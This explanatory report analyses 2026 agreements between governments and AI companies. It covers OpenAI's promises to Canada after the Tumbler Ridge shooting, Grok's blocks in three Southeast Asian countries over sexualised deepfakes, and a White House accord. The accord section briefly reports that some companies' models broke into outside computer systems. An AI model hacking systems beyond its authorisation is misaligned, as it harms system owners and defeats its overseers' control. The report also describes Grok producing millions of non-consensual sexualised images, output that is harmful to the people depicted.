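# Agreements Between Governments and AI Companies After a Specific Incident

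## What a post-incident agreement is

A post-incident agreement is a set of promises that an artificial intelligence (AI) company makes to a government in response to a particular harm or failure, outside any new statute. When an AI product has played a part in a serious harm, the government concerned can ask the company for such promises, apply an existing law, or pass a new one.

Several governments obtained such agreements in 2026. Canadian ministers got promises from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after one of its users committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account months earlier. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make fake sexual images. They restored access after Musk's companies promised safeguards. In September the White House signed an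 accord with six companies after some of them disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems.

Governments combine existing law, new law and company promises. The Southeast Asian governments used their existing powers to block Grok, then accepted promises as a condition of restoring access. In Canada, Global News reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had not ruled out legislation on police referrals even after OpenAI made its commitments. The legal standing of a promise therefore has to be worked out case by case.

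### Terms

An undertaking is a company's stated promise to do or stop doing something, whether or not it is legally binding. For example, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon promising to establish direct points of contact with Canadian police. Undertakings can also be given in person. Musk's X Corp, which runs the social network X, wrote to Indonesia's communications minister, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, but its representatives gave Malaysian officials their assurances at a meeting, according to MLex's *Malaysia restores access to X's Grok following security safeguards* (2026).

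An enforceable undertaking is a promise that a company makes to a court or regulator under a law that sets consequences for breaking it. Under section 87B of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010, for example, the competition regulator can accept a written undertaking and ask the Federal Court to order compliance if the company breaks it.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the pledge remains voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

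A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks one can still face consequences. When Malaysia's communications regulator restored access to Grok, it warned that it would deal firmly with any failure to comply or any violation of Malaysian law, Bernama reported. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that the Philippine cybercrime agency said it would strictly enforce established cybersecurity and online safety protocols. In both countries, a sanction would have to come from rules that applied to Grok before its owners promised anything.

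Leverage is what a government can threaten or offer, such as a ban, a bill, a lawsuit or publicity, to obtain an undertaking from a company. Malaysia had a good deal of leverage. Its regulator blocked Grok on 11 January 2026 and appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Leverage differs from enforcement because a government uses it before the company makes a promise, and the government gives up some of it by lifting a ban. If the company later breaks its promise, officials must decide whether the breach is serious enough to threaten or impose such measures again.

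An accountability gap exists where nobody outside the company can learn of a breach, judge it or impose a consequence for it. The commentary *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) describes one in Canada, where AI companies decide for themselves when to report a dangerous user and face no enforceable consequence for deciding badly.

### Promises made before a harm and after it

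Before there were post-incident agreements, AI companies made pledges in advance of any incident. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, reporting flaws and marking AI-generated images. The commitments called for some third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The White House meant them as a stopgap until Congress could legislate. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on managing severe risks from their most advanced models.

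Neither round responded to a particular injury. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so most of what it governed did not yet exist. A post-incident agreement concerns a product already in use and a specific failure, so outsiders can judge the agreement against that failure. O'Leary, for example, wrote that OpenAI, under its revised rules, would now report the account it had closed in June 2025, and an investigator with access to the conversations could test that claim. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had no such case to work from. The 2023 wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had succeeded, so they had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators before scoring companies. The average score was 53%.

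Because a post-incident agreement is specific, it is also narrow. A promise to remove image-editing tools from Grok addresses the abuse that led to the ban but not the chatbot's next failure. An advance pledge is at least intended to cover harms that have not happened yet.

The White House accord of September 2026 counts as a post-incident agreement because of what prompted it, though it combines incident-specific and general commitments. The signatories said they would ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording to a series of disclosures from three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and its general provisions for internal controls, audits and board committees could have appeared in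 a 2023 agreement.

Governments and AI companies also still make some arrangements before any incident occurs. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

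### Why governments ask for promises

The most obvious attraction of these agreements is speed. The Tumbler Ridge shooting took place on 10 February 2026, four federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February. The Philippines restricted Grok on 16 January and lifted the restriction on 21 January, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Legislatures do not act this quickly, and governments in the middle of a scandal want to show that they have acted. The White House announced its accord five weeks before the midterm elections. At the time, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

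Often there is also no suitable statute. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27, but the bill lapsed when prorogation ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Giansante points out that Canadian banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat, while AI companies have no comparable obligation. The lapsed act might not have created one. As introduced, it would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to notify a minister, rather than the police, of material harm, and it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations.

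In the United States, the lack of a statute is partly a choice. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that President Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. The administration chose the informal route as its policy, rather than settling for it because Congress failed to act.

Southeast Asia does not fit the explanation from missing law at all. The Philippine authorities treated Grok's "undressing" of people in photographs as a cybercrime, and all three governments had the power to block the service. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, they presented the blocks as corrective: access would return once xAI and X had shown compliance with domestic law and put stronger safeguards in place. What they lacked was reach. OpenAI's letter came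 from San Francisco, and Musk's companies are American too. A ministry in Jakarta or Manila can cut off a foreign chatbot, but it cannot easily send inspectors to the developer's offices or make its engineers rebuild the image generator. For that it needs the company's cooperation, and a block is a way of getting it. Within days of the Philippine block the company approached the authorities itself, as Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) recounts. (Distance explains nothing about the White House accord, whose six signatories are all American.)

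OpenAI also held much of the information Canadian ministers needed about Tumbler Ridge. Its automated system had flagged the shooter's account, and human reviewers had weighed it against the referral threshold, the test a company applies when deciding whether to report a user's conversations to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" and closed the account without a report. The company discovered that the shooter had a second account only after the shooter's name became public. A public inquiry with powers to compel evidence might eventually have established all this. By asking, ministers got the company's own account in about two weeks. The government still depends on OpenAI after the promise, since it doesn't know how many flagged users the company decides not to report unless the company tells it.

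Companies have reasons to prefer promises to statutes, some of them legitimate. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let firms try different methods and apply one approach across several legal systems. They also warn that a firm may stay out, claim to take part while changing nothing, carry out only some of the measures, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. Their most serious worry is that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action. That danger seems greater after an incident, because a government that has just announced a success has little reason to check whether the pledge changed anything.

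### The agreements of 2026 compared

| Trigger | Government | Company | Form of the promise | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Canada | OpenAI | Letter to the AI minister; further changes agreed on a video call | None |
| Fake sexual images made with Grok | Indonesia | X Corp | Official letter to the communications minister | Access is conditional and open to review at any time |
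| Fake sexual images made with Grok | Malaysia | X | Assurances at a meeting | Violations "dealt with firmly" |
| Fake sexual images made with Grok | Philippines | xAI | Pledge to the cybercrime agency | Strict enforcement of existing protocols |
| AI models breaking into outside systems | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Two-page signed accord; deadlines added in December | None; "morally binding" |

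BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the video call in the table's Canadian row was between Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No government in the table specified a fine or other fixed penalty for breaking the promise itself.

### Four questions to ask of any agreement

These agreements differ widely, but each can be assessed by asking what exactly the company promised, who can enforce it, who checks whether the company keeps it, and who can see the promise.

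Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show its completion. OpenAI's promise of direct contact points with Canadian police meets that standard fairly well, because it is clear whether a contact point exists. Its promise to continue strengthening its referral criteria meets it poorly, because almost any tightening would count. Whether a promise is new also matters. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of the steps in the White House accord in some form or had previously committed to them.

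Enforcing an agreement requires someone with the authority to act and a remedy to apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism for upholding it. A ministry that can block a chatbot can enforce an agreement more easily, but a block affects every user in the country, which makes it hard to use against a small or doubtful breach.

Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether it has carried out the undertaking. The cases differ on this more than the table suggests. Philippine agencies made a joint technical assessment before they lifted their restriction. Malaysia's regulator cited X's confirmation that the safeguards were in place and said it would keep monitoring. O'Leary's letter named no outside checker. The White House signatories promised independent external auditors, whom the companies themselves will hire.

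Companies' compliance with an agreement can be checked without many people seeing the results. Anyone can read the White House accord, which Trump posted on his social media site, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. None of the accord's four commitments requires a company that fails an audit to tell the government or the public.

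## OpenAI and Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

### The account OpenAI closed

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police after the company's automated system flagged the account. Some of them believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to contact the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

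Canadian law left that decision to the company. Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026) explains that the federal privacy statute for businesses allows a company to disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require it to. OpenAI therefore applied its own rule. In the version it made public that August, a small team of reviewers could refer a conversation to police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

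On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and a teaching assistant at a school, and then herself. Police named her on 11 February. The next day OpenAI asked the provincial government how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman ‘deeply sorry’ over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company had no office in Canada. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that it was thinking of opening one and that its officials had discussed the idea with a provincial representative on 11 February, at a meeting they had arranged before the shooting.

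### The threat to legislate

The public learned of the closed account from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February. By 23 February, Solomon had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain its protocols (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Such a summons has little force by itself. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, noted that Meta's leaders had ignored a summons from Parliament in 2021. She attributed OpenAI's cooperation partly to good public relations.

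OpenAI sent its head of policy, Chan Park, and six colleagues to the meeting on 24 February, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. They described how the company identifies dangerous users, passes cases from software to human reviewers and handles referrals when a young person may be involved. Nobody discussed the shooter's conversations, because the RCMP was still investigating, and Solomon had said beforehand that he was not asking for them. The ministers wanted OpenAI to change its referral threshold but had not seen the case in which that threshold had failed. When reporters raised this, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said there might be a chance to review the case later, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

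OpenAI brought no substantial new safety measures to the meeting, and Solomon said publicly that ministers were disappointed. The company agreed to come back with proposals. The next day Fraser explicitly threatened that the government would make changes itself if they were "not forthcoming very quickly". Ministers said they would do so through two bills, on privacy and online harms (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*).

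The threat was partly credible. The government was already drafting both bills, so it could add a reporting duty without starting a new one, and the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner offered her party's help with a bill that did not restrict free speech online. But ministers had not decided whether either bill would cover chatbots. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, warned that a duty to report would be hard to draft. She said the government had considered one in 2021 but did not act on it after significant pushback.

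Any law would therefore take time, but OpenAI had reasons to respond quickly. It was considering an office in Canada, its conduct was front-page news, and it had already made the change ministers most wanted.

### What the letter promised

O'Leary wrote to Solomon two days after the meeting and copied the three other ministers who had attended. Her letter contains five promises, which she called "immediate commitments". None of them has all the features that make a promise easiest to enforce, or even to argue about: an action, a measurable standard, a date, someone to receive the evidence and a consequence for failure.

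O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government and experts to keep strengthening the referral criteria. She said this would include "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", which is the closest she came to offering evidence, but she did not specify what OpenAI would disclose or to whom. A quarterly count of the Canadian accounts that OpenAI had flagged, banned and referred would show ministers whether the company had become more willing to contact the police.

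The promise of direct contact points with Canadian police is firmer. OpenAI's request to the province on 12 February suggests that the company needed them. But they only help once OpenAI has decided to refer a case, so they would have made no difference in June 2025. O'Leary also promised that information would reach police "expeditiously", but did not say within how many hours.

OpenAI would also do more to direct users to crisis support in their own country or region, such as a local helpline, though the promise of local helplines applies only when it knows the user's location. Anyone can test this without the company's help. A researcher in Canada, for example, can write to ChatGPT as a person in distress and see whether it offers a Canadian number. O'Leary's accompanying statement that the models should emphasize de-escalation is too general to test this way.

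The fourth promise concerns people who open a new account after a ban. OpenAI's existing system for detecting them missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system and prioritize the most dangerous offenders, but she gave no past or future detection rate. This rate is hard to measure because nobody can count the accounts the system misses. Instead, an outside tester could behave like a banned user, open a series of accounts and record how many OpenAI caught.

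Finally, OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The wording does not specify how often, so one review every five years would satisfy it, and it does not require OpenAI to change the thresholds after a review.

| Promise in the letter | Action | Measurable standard | Date | Recipient of evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
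| Strengthen the referral criteria | Partly: work with government and experts | None | None | None; "transparency" to an unspecified audience | None |
| Set up police contact points | Yes | Yes for their existence, none for speed | None | None, though police would know | None |
| Direct users to local crisis support | Yes | Partly: a local helpline where location is known | None | None, though anyone can test it | None |
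| Detect repeat violators | Partly: "strengthening" existing systems | None | None | None | None |
| Review automated detection thresholds | Yes: an assessment | None | "Periodically" | None | None |

The lack of consequences is no surprise in a voluntary letter, but the missing dates are harder to excuse. OpenAI could easily have supplied them, and a deadline gives a minister an obvious occasion to ask whether the company has done what it promised.

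Ministers now had written promises from OpenAI, which had also admitted that the shooter had used a second account and that it would report the first one if it found it today. OpenAI had met the demand for concrete action but still set its own referral threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, objected to that arrangement. He called the changes "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set thresholds that they faced no apparent consequences for missing. Taylor Owen, a McGill University scholar who sits on the government's expert group on online safety, objected to the bargaining itself. He told Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, that regulation should ensure compliance, not serve as a threat to encourage it. The government reconvened Owen's group on the day of the letter, so it was still holding out the threat of regulation.

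### The new referral threshold

OpenAI's automated thresholds determine which conversations a human reviewer sees, and the referral threshold applies only to those conversations. In June 2025 the automated stage worked, at least for the first account, but OpenAI did not refer the case.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since made the referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but OpenAI accepts less explicit evidence of it. Someone who kept discussing shootings for days without naming a place or a date might well not have met the old criteria, but could meet the new ones.

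Some experts still want a broader test for referrals to police. Laidlaw argued that police should hear about a serious concern for people's safety even when the threat is not imminent, but added that they lack the capacity to receive every suspicion. Solomon later told senators that AI companies process 2.5 billion messages a day (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At that volume, even a slightly looser test could send police many more names, most of them of people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can also distress young people and their families.

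O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect but did not report an answer. If her description is right, OpenAI made the most important improvement before the ministers' meeting, and their threat led the company only to disclose it.

OpenAI probably adopted this test before the shooting on 10 February, since O'Leary wrote the letter just 16 days afterwards. If so, the company had already had the test for some time by then but had not applied it to Van Rootselaar's closed account, even though OpenAI says the June 2025 conversations would have met it. Doing so could have led to a referral before the shooting. The letter contains no promise to re-examine old cases.

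Ministers could not check the statement that OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account. They had seen neither the conversations nor the detailed criteria, and British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to share the chat history with the province, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. (Ottawa found that a journalist's disclosures about the chats that month raised "serious questions", as Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported.)

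Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone at OpenAI who reread the conversations in February 2026 knew what the user had gone on to do, unlike the reviewers in June 2025. A fairer test would be to mix the account into a batch of other old cases with the names removed and see whether reviewers using the current criteria picked it out.

### The minister asks for more

Solomon replied on 27 February that OpenAI had not provided "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". He wanted to know how human reviewers make decisions and apply the thresholds, how the company balances privacy against safety, and whether its reviewers properly consider Canadian circumstances. He would put these questions to Altman himself and had ruled nothing out, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). By withholding his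 approval, Solomon kept the threat of legislation available for his talks with Altman, who could commit the whole company.

Solomon and Altman spoke by video on 4 March. Solomon then issued a statement listing what Altman had agreed to. Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes most of the list. Two of the items were already in the letter and three went further, though BetaKit observed that Altman's commitments appeared to mirror the letter closely.

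| What Solomon announced | In the letter of 26 February? | What OpenAI confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact point with the RCMP | Yes, with "Canadian law enforcement authorities" | Promised in the letter |
| Local support for people in distress | Yes | Promised in the letter |
| Review of previously flagged cases, with any missed ones reported to the RCMP | No | Would not comment |
| Assessment of how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in reviewing high-risk cases | No; experts were to advise on the criteria only | No specific confirmation |
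| Full report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators | No; only a promise to improve detection | No specific confirmation |

The last column reflects how little OpenAI said after the call. Its spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed the steps the company was taking, including stronger referral criteria and more attention to "country and community context". The company told Ernst's newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, only that it remained committed to working with the government. The minister's account is thus the only public source for the three additions. He may well have reported the conversation accurately, but if OpenAI later did less than he described, it could say that it had never promised more.

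The review of past cases is the most important addition because it addresses the failure to revisit them. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the review was to cover every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, and that Altman told Solomon it had already begun. It is also the easiest addition to measure, since the RCMP would know how many referrals arrived. Solomon set no public deadline for the review and gave no results when he described it to the Senate on 14 April.

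He has described the role of Canadian experts in several ways. His written statement said OpenAI had committed only to "assess how" it would include them in reviewing high-risk cases. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported him as saying that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office to help evaluate future threats. In the Senate, he said the government had demanded that OpenAI involve Canadian mental health and legal experts when it escalates a case. OpenAI could fulfil the first commitment by considering the idea and deciding against it, whereas the other two would involve Canadians when the company decides whether to call the police. The written statement describes the weakest commitment and is the safest guide to what Altman accepted.

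The promised report on detection systems had no public deadline either, and Solomon did not say whether the public would see it. He did not mention the report when he told senators what he had requested. He told them he had insisted on the RCMP because OpenAI's system had been reporting to the FBI, and he wanted it to report directly to local law enforcement.

Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, and by 10 April the institute had access to all of the company's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

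The government got more from the call than the letter had offered, though mostly as an oral agreement. OpenAI gained a change of tone and more time. Solomon, who had earlier expressed disappointment, now spoke of "immediate actions to strengthen safety and accountability". He told senators that Canada would not rely simply on self-regulation, but that he needed good information to make good law and would respond once he had the institute's assessment.

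The promises also covered only OpenAI. When the company sent its letter, Solomon had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their rules for reporting users, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. He met Anthropic's leaders on the morning of his Senate appearance and said he had raised the subject, but he announced no commitments from them.

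### British Columbia and the apology

Eby had asked for his own meeting, with different aims: an apology, and a national threshold above which every AI company must report, with clear consequences for those that fail to. A provincial premier cannot write federal law, so he had less to threaten OpenAI with than Solomon did, but he could speak publicly for a grieving province. paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia's chief coroner had also just announced an inquest into the shootings that would consider the role of AI. Eby acknowledged that Altman did not have to take part.

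O'Leary and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, also joined the call on 5 March. Altman agreed to apologise to the town and to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting. OpenAI confirmed both commitments that evening, according to CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge, says B.C. premier*. The premier's agreement is therefore better supported by the public record than the federal minister's, although the premier had less formal power over the matter.

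The second commitment is unusual because a mandatory duty would take away the discretion OpenAI had kept in its dealings with Ottawa. Eby wanted the company's help to make the rules effective and workable. A company that handles these cases every day knows things that a legislative drafter doesn't, such as how often a frightening conversation turns out to be fiction. It also has an interest in a reporting threshold that resembles its current one. A common rule would also bind its competitors, whose reporting standards Eby's staff had judged to be worse. Eby acknowledged that OpenAI's standard was better, but he said it was still not sufficient because a company with the option to report could again choose not to.

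Altman's apology came seven weeks later, in a letter dated 23 April. Tumbler RidgeLines published it in full the next day in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). According to CKOM, Krakowka had committed to working with the company so that its public statements would not retraumatise residents. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," Altman wrote of the account his company had banned in June. O'Leary's letter in February had explained the decision not to alert law enforcement but had not apologised for it. Eby called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient".

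The apology is the only commitment from these talks that anyone could confirm was kept from news reports. Altman also made a general pledge to keep working with all levels of government, but he announced no new safety measure.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles violent users. The policy matches the February letter on flexible referral criteria, expert help with difficult cases, local crisis resources and efforts to stop banned users from opening new accounts. It adds that staff investigate the most serious cases further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI did not publish those criteria or the number of people it had reported to police. It also did not mention Canada, the RCMP or the review of past cases that Solomon had announced eight weeks earlier.

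## Grok's return to Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok before negotiating its return, and each kept the right to block it again. Canadian ministers, by contrast, negotiated with OpenAI over a reporting duty that was not yet in any bill.

### The images

Grok has an account on X that answers users in public. From late December 2025, people replied to photographs on X and told Grok to remove the clothes or put the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such an image used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this, usually under a stranger's post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected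 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that in 97.5% of the replies, somebody other than the original poster had summoned it.

Requests for Grok images multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They estimate that at least 1.8 million images from the second period, or at least 41%, were sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

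The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, used AI to help class 12,995 of them as sexualised, and applied that proportion to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

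Its estimate for children, more than 23,000 images, is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low, and mistakes in judging ages could add to the error. Bouchaud sampled 20,000 images from a slightly earlier week, used an AI model to pick out those showing people who looked 18 or younger (2% of the images), and checked those by hand. He found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. The two counts use different weeks and different tests, so neither refutes the other, but the number of children is much less certain than the overall scale. None of these estimates measures how many of the people depicted had consented.

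### The blocks and the laws behind them

Indonesia's communications ministry acted first, on 10 January. According to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026), it relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation whose Article 9 requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The state news agency ANTARA says the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate such material. Because the duty falls on the service, the ministry could act on a finding about Grok's design without first identifying a user who had broken the law. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that the ministry initially found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornography made from real photographs of Indonesian residents.

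On 3 and 8 January, Malaysia's communications regulator sent X Corp and xAI formal notices demanding safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 (TechNode Global, 2026). X's replies dealt mainly with its system for users to report bad images. The regulator objected that this "failed to address the inherent risks" of the tool's design, according to Bernama, and blocked Grok on 11 January. The objection is fair, since users can report an image only after Grok has published it.

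The Philippines followed on 16 January. Because the country has no general AI law, officials cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (Delumen, 2026). The telecommunications commission ordered internet providers to cut access to Grok, and they did so within a day of the minister's announcement.

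### From block to promise

X changed Grok before the meetings and the letter that ended the three blocks. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would stop, worldwide, editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It said it would also switch off the creation of such images by location (geoblocking) wherever they were illegal.

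Indonesia was the last of the three countries to restore access to Grok. At a meeting in Jakarta on 13 January, X told the ministry that it would ensure Grok could not produce pornography and would act against offending accounts, according to the Indonesian National Police's *X Commits to Prevent Grok AI From Generating Pornographic Content* (2026). The ministry kept the block in place. Alexander Sabar, the ministry's head of digital supervision, announced a conditional return on 31 January, after X Corp had sent its letter to the minister, Meutya Hafid. He called the letter "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", as translated in Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). The ministry would test X's claimed measures continuously and could cut access again if it found inconsistencies or further violations.

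Malaysia settled for less than it had first demanded, accepting X's word that safeguards existed in place of evidence that they worked. On 11 January the regulator said it would keep the block until X had put effective safeguards in place. It met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the block two days later based on X's confirmation, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* quotes the regulator as calling the confirmations "initial".

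On the day the Philippines blocked Grok, the country's communications secretary, Henry Aguda, said xAI had already asked him for a meeting and that he was open to lifting the ban immediately, according to GMA News' *DICT*. MLex (2026) summarized his department's statement that day as saying it expected "enforceable protections". A week later the department promised to monitor xAI's "self-policing and regulatory commitments".

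### When the Philippine block ended

Reports differ on when the Philippines lifted its ban because officials announced the move several times. On 19 January the department said that xAI had taken corrective action but told reporters that the ban remained, according to The Manila Times' *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* (2026). Mitra (2026), in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms*, reports that the cybercrime centre announced the end of the ban on Tuesday, 20 January. Reuters reported on 21 January only that the Philippines "will restore" access. Aguda told a briefing the same day that unblocking would follow once officials were satisfied, according to Daily Tribune's *DICT eyes lifting Grok ban with protections* (2026).

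The department resolved the conflict on 23 January by stating that the ban had run from 16 to 21 January, as Rappler's *DICT lifts Grok ban after 'corrective actions' taken on explicit deepfake generation* (2026) reports. Because the department ordered the block, 21 January is the best date for its formal end. Some users may have waited longer to regain access, because each internet provider had to remove the block from its own network.

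### What the company promised

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012; Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009 |
| Block ended | Conditional return announced 31 January | 23 January | 21 January, announced 23 January |
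| Promise, as officials described it | Stronger technical safeguards, restricted features, tighter internal rules, incident response | "Additional preventive and security measures" | First, no image manipulation that allows deepfakes and no pornography; later, tighter limits on prompts about real people |
| What the public can read | A summary of the letter | Almost nothing | Two differing summaries |

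The Philippine promise was initially the most specific. The cybercrime centre said on 21 January that xAI would modify Grok for the Philippines, with "the total exclusion of pornographic content" and without the manipulation features behind the deepfakes, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). That would have been a real concession, because xAI's image generator had included a "spicy mode" for adult content since 2025. Two days later the department described milder changes. According to Newsbytes.PH, xAI had tightened restrictions on prompts involving real people and was enforcing its usage policies more strongly. This is harder to disprove, because filtering requests allows for some failures, whereas one successful deepfake of any kind would show that the manipulation features had not been removed.

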